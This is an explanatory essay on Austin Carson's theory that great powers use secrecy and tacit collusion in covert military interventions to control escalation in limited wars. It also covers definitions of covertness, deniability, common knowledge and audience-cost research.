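# Secrecy in covert intervention as a tool of escalation control

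## Limited war and the puzzle of secret intervention

Covert intervention is military aid, including some personnel, that a state gives to one side in a foreign war while concealing its own role. During the Korean War (1950–1953), Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea for two years. In July 1952, American intelligence agencies estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel were involved and concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way. Neither government gave any public sign of it, and confirmation came only in the 1990s, from Soviet veterans and newly opened archives. The obvious reason for concealment, keeping an enemy ignorant, does not explain this secrecy. The political scientist Austin Carson, in *Secret Wars* (2018), uses the episode to ask why a state would hide an intervention that its rival will detect anyway, and why the rival would help to hide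 it despite having evidence of it.

### Terms

Carson uses several ordinary words in narrow senses. Secrecy, the broadest of them, is the intentional concealment of information from one or more audiences. A government can therefore keep something secret from newspapers and voters while a foreign intelligence service watches it happen. Covertness is a kind of secrecy in which a government intends to conceal its sponsorship of an activity abroad and to avoid acknowledging it. The term concerns who is behind an act, not whether anyone knows its time, place or result. For example, villagers may know that aircraft bombed them but not whose aircraft they were.

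Carson defines an intervention as combat-related aid, including some role for personnel, from an outside state to a combatant in a local war, whether civil or interstate. In an overt intervention, the state sends weapons and people without trying to hide them, and its officials acknowledge its role through their words and conduct. In a covert intervention, the state conceals its role and does not acknowledge it. It may send weapons that have no military markings or seem to come from another country, and it may dress soldiers as civilians or call them "volunteers" or "military advisors". The definition excludes covert surveillance and covert regime change because they do not aim to change what happens on a battlefield.

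Carson holds that major powers almost always discover one another's covert interventions. Aid that runs for months or years is hard to hide completely, and major powers spend heavily on intelligence. The detector, meaning the state that discovers the intervention, often lacks the details but can usually identify the sponsor.

A state with evidence of a covert intervention can either expose it or collude in hiding it. Exposure means publishing the evidence or publicly confirming someone else's allegation. Collusion means keeping the evidence private and staying silent, or issuing a denial, when journalists or third parties make the allegation. A foreign ministry that has a file on foreign pilots but tells reporters it knows nothing about them is colluding in Carson's sense. Winter-Levy (2019) points out in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* that Carson mostly means tacit cooperation,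 which the two sides need never discuss, rather than a secret bargain.

Acknowledgment is a government's official admission of its own act, so an act can be widely known without being acknowledged. Winter-Levy takes a legal example from the scholar Alexandra Perina. State practice helps form customary international law, but an act cannot serve as evidence of that practice if the state responsible refuses to admit it. An admission can therefore have consequences even when it tells nobody anything new.

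### Limited war, escalation and thresholds

In his Hudson Institute review of *Secret Wars: Covert Conflict in International Politics*, Abram Shulsky describes limited wars as conflicts in which the outside great powers do not use their full capabilities. They may restrict the area they fight over, the weapons they use or the forces they commit. Such wars are limited from the great powers' point of view, but the Korean War was hardly limited for Koreans.

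The great powers hope to avoid large-scale escalation. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), John Schuessler's review of Carson's book quotes Carson's definition of the term. A war has escalated on a large scale when it has spread to a whole region or further, or when major powers fight each other in combat that is direct, large and "publicly acknowledged". Unacknowledged fighting between major powers does not meet the second criterion, however many people it kills, so the claim that secrecy prevents escalation risks being true by definition. To have content, the claim has to mean that secrecy kept a war from spreading, or kept the powers from a bigger, open fight that they would otherwise have had.

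In his reply to the reviewers, Carson says he does not assume that leaders dislike escalation in general. A leader who wants to stay in office may threaten force or raise the stakes gradually and still want to avoid a regional or world war.

The standard explanation of how enemies keep a war limited, even when they may not be on speaking terms, comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling began with puzzles about coordination. In one, two parachutists land apart, each with the same map and no radio, and have to find each other. If the map shows many houses and one bridge, both will probably walk to the bridge. It is the one spot that each can expect the other to pick, knowing that the other is reasoning in the same way, even though it is no better a place to stand than any other.

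Two sides in a war can limit it without negotiating if each would rather stop somewhere than not stop at all. Each looks for a conspicuous stopping place, or threshold, that the other will also recognise, such as a river, a national border, the first use of nuclear weapons or the entry of an outside power. A line forty miles beyond the river would not work, because nobody could say why it should be forty miles rather than fifty. A threshold holds because each side expects the other to respect it for as long as it does so itself. This dependence on expectations also makes it brittle. A state that crosses a threshold, even slightly, casts doubt on whether it will respect the next one, and the two sides may have no other obvious place to stop.

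An outside power crosses such a threshold when it enters a local war. Carson quotes another scholar's summary that participants in the wars after 1945 tried to keep them "geographically limited to the immediate overt belligerents", and he emphasizes the word "overt". Major powers killed one another's soldiers in Korea and Vietnam, but they did so partly out of public view, and the visible limits on those wars stayed roughly in place.

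### Why the problem dates from the First World War

Carson begins with the First World War, although states hid things from one another long before 1914. He thinks large-scale escalation became unacceptably damaging then, and that leaders' control over it weakened at the same time.

The first condition is that war between industrial states could now kill a generation of young men, bring down the governments that had started it, and wipe out even the winners' gains. The second is that a regional war could easily grow into a much larger one. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia, and about a week later Russia, Germany, France and Britain were all at war. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, Carson says that leaders learned from this and blamed two causes: miscalculation between governments, and hawkish pressure at home, meaning demands from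 the public or the elite for retaliation or a wider war. These causes form the two halves of his theory.

New machines also made covert intervention possible. Winter-Levy, summarizing the history, stresses aircraft and submarines, which let a state use force without revealing itself. A submarine sinking a freighter at night is much easier to deny than an infantry division marching across a border. According to Carson, strategists took up covert intervention after the war, and governments then got better at it over several decades. Winter-Levy suspects that Carson is too optimistic about how well states learn from experience.

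Schuessler's more basic worry is that the theory needs large-scale escalation to be both so ruinous that every major power wants to avoid it and likely enough that they go to great trouble to do so. If everyone agrees that a general war would be a catastrophe, it is unclear why domestic hawks would have so much influence, or why rivals would find it so hard to convince each other that they want limits. Carson answers by distinguishing intended from inadvertent escalation. A large war can happen without anyone choosing it. For example, one government bombs an airfield in response to an attack, and the other sees the bombing as the end of restraint and retaliates, each believing that it is responding to the other.

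The answer seems adequate, but it does not address Schuessler's further point that the theory implicitly assumes moderate stakes. The major powers in these wars cared enough to send pilots and advisors, but they could accept defeat. Where defeat would be worse than a large war, the powers no longer share an interest in limiting the fighting. Schuessler thinks a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be such a case.

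### Two older explanations of secrecy

Before Carson, scholars mostly explained wartime secrecy in one of two ways. He calls them the operational-security and domestic-dove logics.

According to the operational-security explanation, states hide things from their enemies in order to fight better. An enemy that knows where troops are, or what a new weapon does, can prepare. James Fearon generalized this idea in his 1995 article on the causes of war, arguing that adversaries have incentives to misrepresent their strength and how much they are willing to risk, because an opponent could exploit the truth. Carson's example is China's entry into the Korean War, where concealment helped China achieve surprise.

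According to the domestic-dove explanation, a democratic leader who wants a war, or a bigger one, hides it from voters who would oppose it. Carson's example is the American intervention in Vietnam. The explanation has a basis in liberal theory, much of which assumes that leaders are more warlike than their publics and that democratic institutions restrain them.

If an intervener hides its forces to gain a military advantage, a rival that discovers them should publish what it knows, since exposure helps to identify weaknesses and speeds up countermeasures. If the intervener is hiding the war from doves at home, the rival should also publish, because public anger in the intervener's country would help the rival. Neither explanation gives a rival a reason to withhold the evidence for years.

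Continued denial is also hard to explain if governments use secrecy only to deceive the enemy and doves. Journalists sometimes expose an intervention so thoroughly that it becomes an open secret, widely known but still officially unadmitted, as with Russia's role in eastern Ukraine. By then both audiences know about the intervention and denial can do little to deceive them, yet some governments continue to deny it.

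A defender of the operational-security explanation can reply that a detector may collude by keeping quiet to protect its own sources, because publishing an intercepted message reveals which messages it can intercept. That surely explains some silences. But this motive should produce silence wherever a valuable source is at stake, regardless of the risk of a wider war, while Carson's view implies that silence should be most common where the danger of escalation is high. Researchers can therefore tell the two motives apart in principle, at least where good records survive.

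Carson allows that the older explanations can also be right. In his reply to Schuessler, he compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife: a leader might hide civilian deaths from doves one day and a regional power's sponsorship of a militia from hawks the next. Schuessler suggests that the reason for secrecy depends on timing, since publics are too dovish before a war and too hawkish once it has begun. Carson largely agrees. He built his theory for crises and wars already under way, and he thinks hawkish pressure is worst early on, before the combatants have settled into any limits.

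### Carson's argument

Carson's own explanation borrows a metaphor from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. The play is a limited war, the performers are the rival governments, and the audience is mainly the hawkish publics behind them. Everyone can see what the outside powers do on the frontstage, but usually only the other performers can see what they do backstage. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson's earlier article on Korea, describes the backstage as a place where adversaries can exceed the limits of a war without setting off "hard-to-resist pressure to escalate further". The argument rests on roughly the following premises.

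1. The intervener and its rival both fear large-scale escalation, and both would accept a limited war, even a frustrating one, to avoid it.
2. Visible intervention arouses domestic hawks, who press their leaders to retaliate or to widen the war.
3. Covert intervention arouses them less, because they do not see it or because no government has confirmed it.
4. The rival government can see it all the same.
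5. The rival reads the concealment as a sign of restraint. The intervener cares enough about the war to fight in it, and enough about its limits to avoid an open provocation.
6. Both governments therefore gain from silence. The intervener conceals its role, the detector colludes, and the intervener goes on denying its role even if the press exposes it.

The second and third premises describe a mechanism that works through domestic politics, while the fourth and fifth describe one that works between governments. Protection from hawks would work even if the rival never found out, since a government that knows nothing has nothing to retaliate for. The message of restraint works only if the rival does find out. This is why Carson writes that silence in Korea limited the war because of detection, and not in spite of it. Because the mechanisms have different requirements, one could survive the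 failure of the other. Carson says explicitly that the signal can work whatever the domestic mood is, and thorough exposure by the press would damage the third premise much more than the fifth.

Silence also leaves both governments freer to settle. A leader has trouble signing a compromise after the public has watched foreign pilots shoot down their country's pilots. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered*, an article that covers Carson's cases alongside other work on covert action, calls this benefit "bargaining space".

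States still intervene openly, partly because open intervention usually works better on the battlefield, as Goddard observes in her introduction to the roundtable. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, adds that large armies are hard to hide. By October 1950 UN forces had overrun North Korea, and China could not have pushed them back with a force small enough to conceal. Carson agrees that some missions are unsuited to secrecy, though he notes that even ground troops can be sent in as "volunteers". Leaders also want credit at home, and a president who responds only in secret may seem not to be responding at all. Jessica Weeks raises this problem in her review, and Carson admits he did not develop it. A leader can get around it by intervening both ways, as Lyndon Johnson did when he fought openly in North and South Vietnam and covertly in Laos. States that detect a rival's secret intervention are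 also tempted to expose it for an easy public-relations win.

In Carson's theory, leaders choose between open and secret intervention based on how severe the risk of escalation is. When the risk is low, the advantages of acting openly should prevail, but leaders should turn to secrecy as the risk rises. He expects this most when an intervention could cross one of Schelling's thresholds by bringing great powers into direct combat or carrying the war into new territory.

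Weeks objects that leaders partly choose the risk they run. A dictator who faces little punishment for a failed war may be more willing both to take dangerous steps and to hide them, in which case secrecy would accompany danger without being caused by it. Carson answers that opponents and third parties also shape the risk, and that his secretive leaders include Adolf Hitler, Leonid Brezhnev and Harry Truman, who did not share a regime type. This variety is evidence against regime type as the whole explanation, but it does not show that fear of escalation motivated any of them. The best evidence of that motive is what leaders and their advisers wrote at the time about why they wanted an operation kept secret.

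## What counts as covert

To test whether leaders turn to secrecy when a war threatens to spread, researchers must decide which interventions were secret, and scholars draw that line in different places. Much of the disagreement arises because the word "covert" conflates who knows that a government is behind an operation with whether that government admits it. A government that does not admit its role may have hidden it from everyone, only from the public, or from no one.

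| Case | Who knows the sponsor | Does the sponsor admit it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hidden | Only the intervener and the side it helps | No | Chinese divisions entering Korea in October 1950, before UN troops ran into them |
| Backstage | Rival governments too, but not the public | No | Soviet pilots in the Korean War |
| Open secret | Anyone who follows the news | No | American aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s |
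| Overt | Everyone | Yes | American ground troops in South Vietnam from 1965 |

Fully hidden interventions are hard to illustrate because historians have nothing to cite for an operation that was never revealed. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, accept that some covert actions have never come to light. The Chinese crossing, in which China concealed the movement of an army, stayed hidden only for days. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains that American military doctrine calls an operation "clandestine" when planners conceal the operation itself, such as a patrol that nobody sees, and "covert" when they conceal its sponsor.

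### Three definitions

American law defines covert action by intention. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, an activity is covert if the government intends it to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad and intends that the government's role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". An operation that leaks is therefore still covert in law, because the leak does not change what the government intended. Congress expects leaks, and since 2014 it has required the president to have a written plan for responding to unauthorized disclosures of covert activities. The definition does not easily fit an operation that its planners meant the public to notice.

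The statute also excludes intelligence gathering, traditional military activities and routine support for overt operations. A secret deployment of regular troops could therefore count as a covert intervention under Carson's definition but not as a covert action under the statute. Congress wrote the statutory definition to settle when a president must sign a finding (a written determination that the operation is important to national security) and report it to the intelligence committees.

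*Covert Communication*, by Carson and Yarhi-Milo, defines an action as covert if the state does not acknowledge it and most observers either do not know of it or cannot tell who did it. An action can therefore be covert even if a rival's intelligence service knows everything about it. The paper treats Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, for example, as a way of conveying intentions to adversaries, who must have been able to notice it for this to work.

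The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke uses acknowledgment as her only test of whether an operation is covert. The Austrian, in a review of her book on covert regime change, quotes her definition of it as an operation to replace another state's leaders "where the intervening state does not acknowledge its role publicly". An operation can therefore count as covert even if the public knows about it. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, reports 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. A researcher who excluded operations that newspapers had already exposed would count fewer than 66 as covert.

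| Case | U.S. Code | Carson and Yarhi-Milo | O'Rourke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hidden | Covert | Covert | Covert |
| Backstage | Covert | Covert | Covert |
| Open secret | Covert if the government meant to stay hidden | Not covert | Covert |
| Overt | Not covert | Not covert | Not covert |

The definitions differ only over open secrets, which are the cases that the older explanations of secrecy account for least well. A study that leaves out open secrets cannot test whether Carson explains them any better. Carson includes them, and in his reply to the reviewers he separates acknowledged interventions from unacknowledged ones to make sense of military activity that is visible but denied.

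A government's admission can also cause confusion about whether an operation is covert. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls "acknowledged covert activity" by the United States in Venezuela an oxymoron, because a secret operation stops being covert once the government confirms it. That seems right after the confirmation, but before it the government may well have intended to hide its role, and the legal duties for covert action would have applied.

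### Plausible and implausible deniability

The phrase "plausible deniability" goes back to NSC 10/2, a 1948 directive from the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. The directive called for operations that the government could "plausibly disclaim" if someone uncovered them. The term was still loose forty years later, when John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, told Congress that it was "open to interpretation".

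Cormac and Aldrich argue that even in the early Cold War, sponsors often could not plausibly deny their role. American newspapers described CIA training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Some "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people. Cormac and Aldrich call such operations "implausibly deniable", meaning that the sponsor's role is apparent but unacknowledged. They think American officials and many scholars overlooked this possibility by treating "not apparent" and "not acknowledged" as a single condition.

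In 1964 a British government committee distinguished "untraceable" operations from merely "deniable" ones. Nobody could prove Britain's part in an untraceable operation, and ideally nobody would suspect it. An operation was deniable if there was arguable evidence of British involvement but the government thought it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. By this standard, a deniable operation did not have to deceive its target. During Britain's covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen, for example, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew who was in charge of it and sent them a Christmas card.

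This evidence shows that governments often continued an operation, and kept denying it, after it was no longer secret. It cannot establish what share of covert action was implausibly deniable, because the operations that scholars can study are disproportionately the ones that became public.

The political scientist Michael Poznansky distinguishes a state's denial that it sponsored an operation from a leader's denial of having known about it. States deny sponsorship mainly for international reasons, and many people can expose them. Leaders deny knowledge mainly to escape blame at home, and far fewer people can contradict them. Poznansky thinks leaders' denials conflict with democratic norms, but he sees little conflict between those norms and states' denials. His example of a leader's deniability is the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which officials under Reagan worked outside the established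 channels to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, was referring to this protection when he said, in a remark O'Rourke quotes, that covert action was meant to ensure that things "did not explode in the President's face". Presidents have since been required to sign findings, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

Carson's theory depends on the state itself denying involvement. If a president says that American officers took part but that he knew nothing about it, he gives the other side's hawks an official admission, though blaming a rogue official may soften it.

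### Covertness by degrees

Dan Reiter, reviewing Carson's book in Goddard's roundtable, objects that states choose among many degrees of secrecy, along several dimensions, rather than between covert and overt. He acknowledges that Carson partly allows for this, but thinks the choices are even more varied. Three awkward cases support his view.

In Korea, China fought with massive regular forces, and nobody doubted who had sent them. Beijing called them "volunteers", admitting that Chinese citizens were fighting but not that the Chinese state was at war. Reiter classes the intervention as overt, which is right if the test is whether others knew who was behind it. Judged by what Beijing acknowledged, it falls somewhere between an open secret and an overt intervention.

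Spain's Blue Division fought in the German army on the Eastern Front during the Second World War, while Spain stayed officially out of the war. The Spanish government openly let volunteers join. Reiter places the division further from open state intervention than Germany's force in the Spanish Civil War, which Berlin sponsored and tried hard to hide. But the Blue Division was the more open one if judged by how much outsiders knew. It differed from an ordinary overt intervention mainly in how much responsibility the state took for it.

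In 2014 Russian soldiers appeared in Ukraine in uniforms without insignia. Outside observers soon identified them, but Moscow kept denying their presence, which made the intervention an open secret. Cormac and Aldrich note that some of the audience was still confused, because mainstream Western news outlets reported the denials respectfully alongside ample evidence against them. Vladimir Putin admitted Russian involvement after the operations had ended, though he still distinguished regular soldiers from covert operatives. The intervention therefore became partly overt, but only once the admission could no longer affect the fighting.

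An account of who knows about an operation needs to say when they knew and how certain they were. An account of what a government admits needs to specify whether it admits that its citizens are there, that it sent them, or that it is at war. Officials can also stop short of both admission and denial. British ministers neither confirm nor deny intelligence operations. Reagan hinted at American aid to the Afghans. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that British intelligence was arming them, partly because a denial would have given Moscow less reason to seek a political settlement.

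Formal theorists can treat uncertain knowledge as a probability. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025) models a government that can take a public action, which its audience always sees, and a secret action, which the audience sees only some of the time. The best way to stay deniable depends on how likely the secret action is to be discovered. However, the audience in the model objects to the secret policy itself, so the model fits a government hiding its actions from doves better than one hiding them from hawks.

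Reiter's scale barely weakens the domestic half of Carson's theory, since hawkish anger can grow gradually as evidence accumulates. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that overt intervention is one of Schelling's thresholds, because a threshold has to be conspicuous and a continuous scale from secret to open has no obvious stopping point. Official acknowledgment is probably the best candidate for a threshold, since it happens on a particular day and in particular words, whereas nobody can say exactly when enough people suspect an operation. O'Rourke's broad test may therefore be the most useful one for studying limited war, even though it counts as covert some operations that were hardly secret.

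Drawing on Reiter's review, Goddard asks a related question about why a convention such as calling soldiers "volunteers" should mark an intervention as covert at all. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling to argue that people generally follow a convention because they expect others to, often because others did so last time. By 1950 the label had a precedent, since Italy had called its troops in the Spanish Civil War volunteers. If other governments already knew what the label meant, it did not have to fool anyone.

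### The fig leaf and common knowledge

Reiter's other, more fundamental objection concerns denials that governments often accompany with a diplomatic "wink", so that everybody knows what they are doing even though they will not admit it. Carson argues that such denials help to control escalation. Reiter replies that this is one instance of a general human habit of tacitly ignoring what everyone knows, and that the theory does not explain why the habit works. He asks why people bother to pretend when the truth is "common knowledge".

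Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is stricter than the ordinary sense, in which common knowledge is whatever most people know. An open secret can meet the first condition and fail a later one. Lewis gave an early account of common knowledge in *Convention*, and the economist Robert Aumann formalized it mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

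An example shows why the later conditions matter. Two senators, Adams and Brooks, both want to demand retaliation against a country whose pilots are secretly fighting theirs. If both speak out, each gains 1 unit of political standing. A senator who speaks out alone looks reckless and loses 3. A senator who stays silent gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other senator will speak out, the expected gain from speaking out is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 3/4.

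Suppose both senators have read the intelligence file, but each thinks there is only an even chance that the other has. A senator who has not read it will say nothing, so *p*, the chance that the other senator speaks, is at most 1/2. Speaking is then worth at most −1, so both stay silent about what they know.

An aide now tells each senator in private that the other has read the file. Neither has any reason to think that the aide has spoken to the other. As far as Adams can tell, Brooks is still unsure whether Adams has read it. A senator who is unsure stays silent, so Adams expects Brooks to stay silent and does the same. Brooks reasons in the same way, and neither acts. Further private messages would not help, because each senator would still be unsure whether the other had received the same message.

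A public admission by the foreign government would remove the doubt. Each senator would hear it, know that the other had heard it, and know that the other knew this. They could then make their demand together, but they might still keep quiet, since silence is the safe choice for a senator who expects the other to stay silent.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, applies this reasoning to everyday life in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025). The boy who shouts that the emperor is naked tells the crowd only what it can already see, but he changes what each person knows about what the others know. Pinker argues that people use hints and polite fictions to avoid creating common knowledge that would force them to change how they deal with one another. This is the kind of general explanation Reiter wanted. Even a denial that deceives nobody can leave each hawk unsure whether the other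 hawks will treat the matter as settled.

The common-knowledge explanation works less well after thorough press coverage, because a story on every front page can make a government's role common knowledge without any admission. If denial still helps at that point, an admission must reveal something more, perhaps that the intervener is willing to own the act in public and so challenge its rival openly. People could all know whose pilots were flying, and know that everyone else knew, without seeing the flights as an open challenge. This is plausible, but the theory of common knowledge does not establish it. Survey experiments on denial are a better guide to whether people respond this way.

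Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, explains implausible deniability differently, arguing that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences on whom a state's power depends. On this view, a state would presumably maintain an implausible denial when admitting the action would undermine the story. The two accounts are compatible, since a public admission tends to damage a story more than private doubts do.

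### Front stage and backstage

Common knowledge is relative to a group, so rivals can have it while the public does not. Erving Goffman's theatre analogy in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) describes such a situation. Goffman observed that people manage the impressions they give differently in different places. Hotel waiters are attentive in the dining room, the front stage, but complain about the guests in the kitchen, the backstage. The staff all know what the kitchen is like, and they know that their colleagues know. A guest may suspect the truth, but the guests have no such common knowledge among themselves.

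Carson compares rival governments to staff working backstage, where each can see that the other is saying nothing about the covert fighting. The governments also need some common understanding of what covert conduct means. O'Rourke quotes Carson and Yarhi-Milo's claim that states share "a basic communicative grammar" for it. She doubts that covert conduct is always so easy to interpret, because states have many reasons besides signalling to act covertly, and a rival may not realise that anyone is sending a message.

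Goffman also saw that audiences help performers. Guests who overhear a quarrel in the kitchen may pretend not to have noticed, because they too want the dinner to go smoothly. He called this tact. A state that detects another state's covert intervention and helps keep it secret is doing something similar.

The analogy is imperfect because waiters have the same employer and want the same dinner to succeed, while the governments in Carson's wars are trying to shoot down each other's aircraft. Their only common interest may be keeping the war limited.

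## Public pressure to retaliate

Two governments that want to keep a war limited may still fail if their publics demand retaliation for the other side's actions. Carson expects covert intervention to reduce this pressure from domestic hawks, because people rarely demand retaliation for attacks they don't know about.

### How one visible act leads to the next

If Moscow had announced in 1951 that Soviet pilots were shooting down American aircraft over Korea, the pilots would have become a public challenge as well as a military problem. American commanders could manage the military problem by changing routes or adding escorts. But after an announcement, members of Congress who wanted a wider war would have called for strikes on the pilots' bases in China, and Truman would have had to order the strikes or explain why he was letting Soviet pilots kill Americans. If he had ordered them, Soviet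 and Chinese leaders would have had to retaliate for a visible attack on their own side or explain why they hadn't. Each retaliation would have created public pressure for another, whether or not any of the leaders wanted a bigger war.

Publicity can arouse hawks on both sides. Hawks in the state that detects the intervention want to punish the intervener, and the intervener's own hawks may insist on winning once they learn that their country is fighting. An intervener therefore has reason to watch public opinion in other countries too. Winter-Levy describes German records from the Spanish Civil War that show Berlin adjusting its covert role to avoid strengthening hawks in France and Britain.

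Some of the pressure comes from what Goffman called face, the public image that a person claims and others can honour or damage. Someone who overhears an insult can pretend not to have heard it, but someone insulted in front of friends has to reply or lose face. Likewise, a government can ignore a covert attack more easily than an open one.

Leaders also worry about losing face abroad. Abram Shulsky, in his review of Carson, points out that a government that complains about an intervention and then does little about it shows rivals and third parties that it is weak. A government might therefore keep quiet even if nobody at home were pressing it to retaliate, so silence alone does not show that a leader feared domestic opinion.

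### When restraint costs more than retaliation

An example with invented numbers shows how secrecy could change a leader's decision. Suppose a leader who does not retaliate loses 10*s* units of political support, where *s* is the share of the public that knows about the rival's intervention. Retaliating is as bad for the leader as losing 6 units of support, mainly because it could start a wider war. The leader retaliates when 10*s* is greater than 6, or when more than 60% of the public knows.

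The same actions by a rival's forces can lead a leader to retaliate or hold back, depending on how much of the public knows about them. If the rival intervenes openly and 90% of the public knows, holding back does the leader 9 units of political damage, and the leader retaliates. The damage falls to 2 units if the intervention is covert and only 20% knows, so the leader holds back.

The difference grows over several rounds of retaliation. Suppose leaders vary in how reluctant they are to retaliate, and every level of reluctance from 0 to 10 units is equally likely. A leader retaliates if that level is below 10*s*, which happens with probability *s*. The probability of retaliation is 90% against an open intervention and 20% against a covert one. Suppose also that the war becomes large only if there are three retaliations in a row, and that each decision is independent.

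| Who sees the fighting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public sees every round | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| The public sees little of any round | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| The first act is covert, but the answer to it is open | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16% |

Secrecy makes a single retaliation 4.5 times less likely and three successive retaliations about 90 times less likely. Most of this reduction disappears in the last row, where one leader answers a covert act openly and the later rounds take place in public. Secrecy therefore limits escalation much more when both sides keep their responses hidden.

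Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain the longer an operation runs. An operation with a 10% chance of exposure each month has only about an 8% chance of staying hidden for two years. An intervention as long as the Soviet one in Korea would probably be exposed unless the monthly risk were much lower.

The pressure on a leader to retaliate depends on how many people know about the intervention and whether they can punish the leader for restraint. The example also leaves out this second factor, because it gives equal weight to everyone who knows. In practice, a leader may have more to fear from twenty senators who have seen an intelligence file than from a million voters who have read a rumour.

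### Audience costs

The main research on whether publics punish restraint concerns audience costs, the domestic political penalty a leader faces for making a public threat and then backing down. James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain why a democracy's threats might be credible. If voters punish bluffing, a leader who makes a public threat probably means it. The same punishment is a danger for Carson's purposes, because a leader who has publicly promised to keep foreign powers out of a war will find it hard to ignore one that visibly enters.

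Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) gave the first direct evidence that the public punishes leaders who back down from a threat. Tomz asked Americans to read about a country that was invading its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead without American intervention in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the broken threat. Respondents judged the president more harshly when he had backed down, and the penalty grew the further he had escalated before doing so. It was largest among politically active people, whose disapproval a leader has most reason to fear.

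Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, showed that this comparison mixes two complaints. A president who threatens and then backs down has been inconsistent, but he has also made a threat that some people opposed. Separating the two complaints, Kertzer and Brutger found that earlier experiments had probably overstated how much people care about consistency. Part of what looked like punishment for weakness was punishment for belligerence, which complicates a theory of hawkish pressure. The size of the penalty also depends on who the leader's supporters are.

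The basic finding has nonetheless held up outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2024) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found broadly similar results across the seven countries. All seven are democracies, however, and several of the interveners in Carson's cases were not.

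Historical evidence is less favourable to the theory. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid the unambiguous threats that would trap them, and that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. Kenneth Schultz had already argued that leaders who fear punishment will avoid making empty threats, so historians will rarely see the punishment. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to confirm from history.

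Surveys now provide solid evidence that citizens dislike empty threats, but the evidence that this dislike decides what leaders do in a crisis is much weaker. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) raises the further problem that audience costs make a threat more credible only if people in the rival country recognise them. This matters less for Carson's domestic mechanism, because leaders can fear their own voters whether or not foreigners notice.

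A more serious gap is that audience costs concern a leader's own earlier threat, and a leader who discovers foreign pilots in a war may never have threatened to respond. Experiments on broken threats show that such a leader would be wise not to make one, but not that voters would insist on retaliation if the leader had said nothing.

### Rally effects

Research on rally effects, which are rises in a leader's popularity during an international crisis, comes closer to this situation. For example, George W. Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose from about 51% just before the September 11, 2001 attacks to 90% two weeks later. According to John Schuessler's review in Goddard's roundtable, Carson cites rally effects, along with nationalism and audience costs, as evidence that leaders who prefer restraint face hawkish pressure.

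But the public can rally behind a leader who does not use force. Jimmy Carter's approval nearly doubled in the weeks after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, although he did not use force at first. The gain had vanished by the following summer. A public provocation may therefore give a leader some room for restraint early on, before impatience builds. This fits poorly with Carson's view that hawkish pressure is worst at the start of a war.

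Hawks may also accept a response that does not widen the war. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (2026) argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis. If a cyberattack would satisfy voters as much as an air strike, leaders may be able to meet public demands for a response without escalating.

### Whether the public is really the hawkish side

Carson's mechanism depends on publics being more warlike than their leaders, but much of the research on deception in democracies finds the opposite. Schuessler's own research covers three presidents, Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush, who each told the country that others were forcing him into a war he would rather have avoided. Schuessler suspects that many politicians did not believe these claims but went along with the fiction that war was a last resort. The three presidents were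 moving towards war and used deception to bring a reluctant country with them.

Schuessler accepts that leaders might also hide things from hawks, but asks what it would imply about democracy if both accounts are true. Presidents would deceive voters to get into wars and then deceive them again to keep the wars small. He tentatively answers that the public's mood changes once a war begins, drawing on George Kennan and Hans Morgenthau, two realist thinkers of the early Cold War.

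Carson replies that secrecy serves several purposes and that his theory covers only crises and wars already under way. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that secrecy alone is not evidence for his theory. A researcher who finds that a president hid an operation during a war still has to find out which audience he was hiding it from.

Timing may not be the best explanation either. Kennan and Morgenthau assumed that public opinion was volatile and incoherent, a view later scholars largely abandoned. In 1992 the political scientist Bruce Jentleson proposed that Americans judge a use of force by its purpose, and are more willing to restrain an aggressor than to remake another country's government. On that view, the same voters could, at any stage of a war, favor retaliation against Soviet pilots for killing Americans but oppose sending an army to overthrow a regime.

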